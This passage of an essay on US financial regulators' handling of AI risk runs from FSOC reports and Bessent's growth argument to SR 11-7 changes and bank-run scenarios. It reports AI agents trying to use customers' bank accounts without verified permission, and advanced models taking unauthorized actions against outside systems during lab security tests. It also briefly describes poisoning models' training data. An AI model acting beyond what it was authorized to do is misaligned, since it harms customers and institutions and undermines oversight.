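Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) that AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. Prices could then become harder to interpret, and central banks could be at a disadvantage in dealing with markets. He recommended separate markets that preserve a human fallback, along with simpler rules for central banks. His argument is theoretical, and it implies that variety among models would be only a partial remedy, because these problems would remain even if every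 agent were unique.

### Faster bank runs

Barr's most novel warning was that a bank could lose its deposits before its managers or regulators had time to respond if many customers let AI agents manage their savings. Such an agent could move a customer's money without being asked when it detected a better interest rate elsewhere or a sign that the bank was in trouble. Digital banking had already helped to speed up the runs of March 2023.

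No run of this kind has taken place, but Barr reported an early sign of the conditions for one. Large banks had already caught AI agents attempting to use customers' accounts when the banks could not check that the customers had given permission or wanted what the agents were doing. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that he also thought even legitimate agents could overwhelm traditional safeguards.

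The example counts against the view that existing rules on models are enough. A bank could have excellent controls on its own AI, or use no AI at all, and still lose its deposits if its customers' AI agents moved their money elsewhere. SR 11-7 would not have applied, because the models belong to somebody else. Rules on liquidity would still help, although supervisors might have to assume much faster withdrawals than they do now.

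### Concentrated suppliers and AI-enabled attacks

Figures on concentration in AI are scarce, and some of the best come from Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 120 financial firms in 2024. A third of the firms' AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17 percent in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44 percent of all the times firms named a model provider, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 percent in their category. These figures partly support Gensler's prediction, though cloud computing was much more concentrated than the supply of models. The percentages are based on how often firms named a supplier, which is a poor guide to how badly they would suffer without it.

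Cyberattacks could make that dependence dangerous sooner than herding does. An attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software can hit many institutions at once, and AI can make such flaws faster and cheaper to find. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised the matter in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August 2026. In a summary of the letter, FSB (2026) called cyber risk the most immediate concern from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

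Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quoted the letter's warning that dependence on "highly concentrated third-party service providers" increased the danger of system-wide disruption. Andrew Bailey urged firms to prepare for several institutions going down at the same time, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing on them. Britain's National Risk Register describes a similar worst case, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial institutions' drives, restoration could take years, and people who no longer trust their account balances rush to withdraw their money.

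This scenario has not occurred. Advanced models have, however, taken unauthorized actions against outside systems during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. Companies such as Microsoft were also issuing more software fixes. Martin reported that, as of early September, attackers had not widely exploited the newly disclosed flaws. The evidence for attackers' new capabilities is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence of damage to finance.

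Market participants seem to share this ordering of the risks. Reuters reported that 87 percent of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November 2026 stability report cited AI as a salient risk. They mentioned cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI projects, and a slowdown in AI earnings that could pull down the stock market. The last two concern AI as an investment and would be dangerous even if no bank used the technology. Barr put AI companies' off-balance-sheet obligations at more than $3 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The 87 percent figure therefore shows widespread concern about AI but only weakly supports Gensler's theory.

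International regulators' practical advice has stayed closer to Yellen's approach. In June 2026, the FSB proposed 12 voluntary "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI (FSB 2026). Four cover governance, six cover the stages of developing and using a system, and two cover cyber, technology and third-party risks. The FSB said it had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, offered limited praise in its *Response to Consultation*, calling the list of risks "comprehensive at the level of the individual institution". Gensler had said something similar about the Council's report in 2023.

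## What regulators did next, and the Bessent Council's different view

Within a year of the listing, the Council, still chaired by Janet Yellen, described the system-wide dangers of AI that its 2023 report had omitted. Scott Bessent, who became Treasury Secretary in January 2025, thought the Council had been treating too many things as dangers, and under him it began looking for ways to bring more AI into finance. Neither chair proposed a specific new rule for AI, but the existing rules that Yellen had relied on changed a good deal.

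### The conference and the consultation

In 2023 the Council recommended that regulators monitor AI and build up expertise. The clearest result was a conference on AI and financial stability, which the Council and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held on 6 and 7 June 2024. It was the Council's first such event in almost a decade. Lee (2024), in *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, cited the listing and its recommendations and called the conference "an outgrowth of the Council's work on AI".

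In her speech that day, Yellen also cited the listing and went well beyond her brief remarks of the previous December. She applied the Council's Analytic Framework to AI, which the 2023 report had not done, and named four of its eight vulnerabilities: models could be complex and opaque, firms' risk management might not account for AI, many market participants might rely on the same data and models, and a few vendors might supply the models, data and cloud services. The last two were close to what Gary Gensler had argued in December, so Yellen, the Council's chair, had now publicly accepted much of his diagnosis.

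She did not share his view that existing guidance would fall short even if updated. She said regulators were "not starting from scratch" and pointed to their guidance on model risk and outside vendors, but conceded that AI raised new issues. She also suggested scenario analysis, in which regulators and firms imagine a specific event, such as an error in a widely used trading model, and work out whom it would hurt. This suits AI because there are few past failures to study. The Council's next annual report did not include scenario analysis among its recommendations on AI.

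In the speech, Yellen also announced a public request for comment on how financial firms were using AI. The Treasury received just over 100 letters and published its findings on 19 December 2024. It recommended that regulators look for gaps in existing rules and clarify what supervisors expect, and that firms check that each use of AI complies with the law before deploying it. The administration left office a month later, so the search for gaps fell to successors who had other priorities.

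Yellen attributed the Treasury's March 2024 report on cybersecurity and fraud to President Biden's executive order, which predated the listing, so the listing did not prompt all of the Treasury's work on AI that year.

### What the 2024 annual report added

FSOC's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), which the Council approved on 6 December 2024, again listed AI among its 14 vulnerabilities. The Council repeated its earlier concerns about explainability, data and bias, and adopted the definition of AI in federal law, having settled on none the year before. It then devoted about a page to how AI could cause problems across the financial system.

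One danger was the herding that Gensler had described. The Council thought it could make prices swing further in a crisis and leave firms shorter of cash. Complexity adds to the danger because regulators may struggle to see which systems are connected.

The Council raised a similar concern about data. An attacker can "poison" a model by planting false examples in the data it learns from, and if several firms use the same dataset, one attack can corrupt all their models. An accidental error in that dataset could do the same.

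The Council thought the danger of vendors' errors spreading was greatest among small banks and credit unions, which often lack the staff to check a supplier's methods. If the service is also hard to replace, its customers have few ways to protect themselves when it fails. This matches the framework's third channel, the loss of a critical service. The Council's section on outside suppliers gave a recent example of that channel, though AI was not the cause. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Many financial firms suffered only because their suppliers used the software, which illustrates Gensler's point that a firm may not know what it depends on.

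These pages address the largest omission in the 2023 report, but they only list possibilities and don't estimate how many lenders share a model or how much damage a joint failure would do. The Council recommended that agencies build expertise in the *systemic* risks of AI and keep their policies up to date. It did not ask for data on which firms use which models, even though it supported collecting more data on private credit and hedge funds in the same report.

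### The 2025 annual report

FSOC's *2025 Annual Report*, which the Council approved on 11 December 2025, sets out four priorities, each with recommendations: the Treasury market, cyber risk, bank regulation and AI. It has no list of vulnerabilities. A separate section on developments to monitor covers ten other markets and types of institution. The AI section, formerly titled "The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services", is now titled "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability" and does not mention the 2023 listing.

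| In the section on AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of AI | One of 14 vulnerabilities | One of 14 vulnerabilities | One of four priorities |
| Herding and shared models | Absent | Possible causes of instability | Absent |
| AI vendors | Mainly a data security concern | Concentration could spread errors | Useful to small banks, but a source of dependence |
| Exposure to AI companies | Absent | Absent | Institutions should manage it |
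| Main recommendation | Monitor AI and build expertise | Build expertise in systemic risks and update policies | Find uses for AI and rules that impede it, while monitoring risks |

Most of the 2025 section is about benefits. Lenders can use cash-flow records to assess applicants with little or no credit history. Regulators can use AI too. One Council agency used machine learning to find errors in firms' filings, and another credited AI with helping to prevent or recover more than $4 billion in improper payments.

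The section's main discussion of risk is a single paragraph, in which the Council raised a new issue by telling institutions to watch their exposure to AI companies, whose share prices assumed strong future earnings. A bank could lose money on that exposure without using any AI itself. The Treasury later went further, drafting a report that warned of extensive economic risks if the AI market repeated the dotcom bubble, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026).

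### Bessent's case, and the reply to it

In a letter at the front of the 2025 report, Bessent pointed out that the Dodd-Frank Act never defines financial stability. He argued that stability depends on economic growth and on economic security, meaning a country's ability to produce what it needs and to obtain the rest reliably. When incomes rise, debts become easier to repay, and banks earn more and can build up capital against losses. Regulators usually weigh the burden of each rule separately and rarely add up the total. Bessent reasoned that rules meant to make the system safer could weaken it if their combined burden slows growth.

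Faster growth does reduce debt relative to income if the debt itself stays fixed. If a country's private debt equals a year's income, ten years of 3 percent annual income growth would lower it to about 74 percent of income, while 1 percent growth would lower it only to about 91 percent.

According to the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, he complained that the old reports had described nearly every sector, major market and major financial institution as a vulnerability. The complaint has some merit, since the 2023 list was unranked and its advice on AI was mostly to keep watching. *FSOC Worries A Lot, Watches, Waits*, an assessment by the consultancy FedFin from when AI was a new subject for the Council, similarly criticized the Council for doing little more than highlighting AI and adding it to everything else that agencies were supposed to monitor.

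Bessent's best argument on AI, made at the December 2025 meeting, was that old rules discourage firms from experimenting when nobody is sure how the rules apply. The Council had added to the uncertainty in 2023, when it wavered over whether existing requirements applied to AI. A small bank that is unsure which rules apply may well decide not to use a helpful fraud detector, which leaves its customers less safe.

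The reply is that debt rarely stays fixed in a boom. If debt grows by 6 percent a year while income grows by 3 percent, the country in the example ends the decade with debt at about 133 percent of income, and is more fragile than when the decade began. Lending and house prices rose fast before the crisis of 2007–2009, which is why Congress created a council to look for dangers while times are good. Growth helps a financial system absorb losses, but it doesn't show whether many firms are about to make the same mistake.

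The new format is also less selective than Bessent suggested. It has four priorities and ten areas to monitor, for a total of 14 headings, the same number as before. The Council dropped climate-related risk, moved outside suppliers into the section on cyber risk, and gave household credit and bank regulation their own headings. Keeping the same number of headings also weakens the charge that the Council stopped looking for risks. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, told the meeting that the focus on growth would not displace the monitoring of financial stability.

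The absence of herding from the report is harder to explain. A wish to concentrate on fewer subjects doesn't explain it, because AI was one of the four the Council chose. The Council had described the problem a year earlier, and no evidence had since disproved it. At the meeting, only Lise Kruse, North Dakota's banking regulator and a nonvoting member, spoke in favor of clearer standards on AI. She said the industry would benefit from baseline expectations for managing risk that apply to any technology. The voting members approved the report unanimously.

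### The working group and the roundtables

Bessent presented the Council's AI Working Group as new, although a group of that name had already been studying risks under Yellen. The group's mandate was now to help agencies adopt AI, identify rules that hindered financial firms, and assess AI's effects on financial stability. In the closed part of the December meeting, a Treasury official gave examples of what the last task covered, including a mismatch between AI investment and actual use, and dependencies in credit, energy and supply chains.

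FSOC's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* brought banks, technology companies and regulators together at four roundtables on strategy and governance, valuable uses of AI, cybersecurity and risk management, and financial stability. The first was on 4 March 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke at the cybersecurity roundtable. Her speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, drew attention to how quickly AI tools were changing (Bowman, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) dated the speech 27 April and published it on 1 May.

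Cyberattacks soon made risk a central concern for the Treasury again. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported in June that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money. Williams (2026), in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*, reported that by September members of both parties were pressing Bessent about AI at a House hearing. Cyber risk fits Bessent's framework more easily than herding does. His 2025 report had already made it a priority and endorsed exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an attack, a practical form of the scenario analysis that Yellen had suggested for AI.

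The Council met on 15 July 2026. Treasury staff briefed the members on the results of the four roundtables and the working group's progress, according to a Chinese-language news report, *美金融穩定監督委員會聚焦AI與地緣政治風險 列2026年監管重點* (方, 2026). The quarterly update at the meeting covered the effects of AI on jobs and capital markets.

Members also discussed public comments on new guidance for designating nonbank financial companies. As Treasury staff had outlined it the previous December, the guidance would require the Council to weigh costs against benefits and to assess how likely a company is to get into serious trouble. A "threat to financial stability" would again mean the potential for severe damage to the broader economy. These changes would make designation harder, the opposite of what Rohit Chopra had wanted. But the outline would also let the Council vote to ask an agency in writing to address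 a risk, which could be useful for AI.

AI was less prominent at the meeting of 29 September. According to the Treasury's account, reproduced in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), staff covered "financial and technological innovation" in a quarterly update, but AI was not a separate item. The members also heard about household finances, fraud, and the banking agencies' work to simplify their rules.

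The Council does not appear to have published its 2026 annual report as of 5 December. Its members approved the previous three between 6 and 14 December, so it is not yet late. The report will be the first chance to see whether the roundtable on financial stability led the Council to return to the subject of shared models.

### What happened to the existing rules

Yellen's approach in 2023 relied on existing rules, so later changes to those rules matter at least as much as the Council's own work. The changes came after the listing, but they are part of a broader effort to lighten bank supervision, and there is little sign that the listing caused them.

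Regulators changed the guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, in two steps. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told community banks, which it defined as those with up to $30 billion in assets, that they could adapt their model checks to their size and need not validate every model each year. In April 2026 revised guidance replaced SR 11-7 and excluded generative AI. ABA Banking Journal reported that Bowman thought regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future", while banks were relying on existing frameworks to manage AI.

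The exclusion settled a question that the Council had left open in 2023, and there is a reasonable technical case for it, since the old guidance dealt with numerical estimates. But regulators did not replace the expectations they removed. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, wrote that regulators had signaled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance, and argued that banks must still confront the risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, was more optimistic. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he thought examiners already had tools to make sure that banks' AI systems operate safely.

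Supervision of bias also narrowed. In July 2025 the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Deliberate discrimination remained unlawful, but the Council's 2023 worry about biased credit models was largely about disparate impact.

The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its one major proposal in this area. In July 2023, five months before the listing, it had proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics", which covered AI and simpler tools that brokers and investment advisers use to influence customers. If a tool put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's, for example by nudging customers to trade more often because the firm earned money on each trade, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. The commission withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025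 along with 13 others. The rule would have protected investors but done little about herding, since a tool without conflicts can still give everyone the same advice.

### Lighter treatment for low-risk AI

Bowman argued for easing supervision further in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (Bowman, 2026), which she delivered on 7 July 2026 at an event on the Financial Stability Board's draft practices for adopting AI. Randall (2026), in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*, reported her view that the controls a regulator expects should depend on how much a use of AI matters to the institution or its legal duties. She thought practices designed for large banks with complex systems would not suit small banks with simple ones. She stressed that these were her own opinions.

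In another July speech, however, Bowman said that using AI to influence credit decisions on individual customers raises more substantial legal difficulties than other uses, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026). In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman: AI cyber threats need 'proactive risk management'* that she wanted bank boards and managers to take an active part in preventing cyber incidents.

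Proportionality makes sense for individual banks, since a lender that uses AI to draft letters shouldn't need the same paperwork as one that uses it to price mortgages. But a use that is minor at each bank can be major across all of them. If 800 community banks, each with 20,000 customers, bought the same fraud filter and a bad update made it block legitimate payments, 16 million people could be unable to pay their bills that morning, though no single bank would look important to an examiner. The Council had warned in 2024 that a vendor's errors were most likely to spread among small institutions. A supervisor could keep the lighter treatment for each bank and examine the vendor closely, but that requires legal power over the vendor.

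The Council had asked Congress for that power in 2023. Markets Media reported that the Council repeated the request in 2024 on behalf of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the National Credit Union Administration and other agencies. In 2025 the Council asked only on behalf of the housing agency, despite the 2023 attack on a supplier to credit unions. Congress had not acted by then and does not appear to have done so since.
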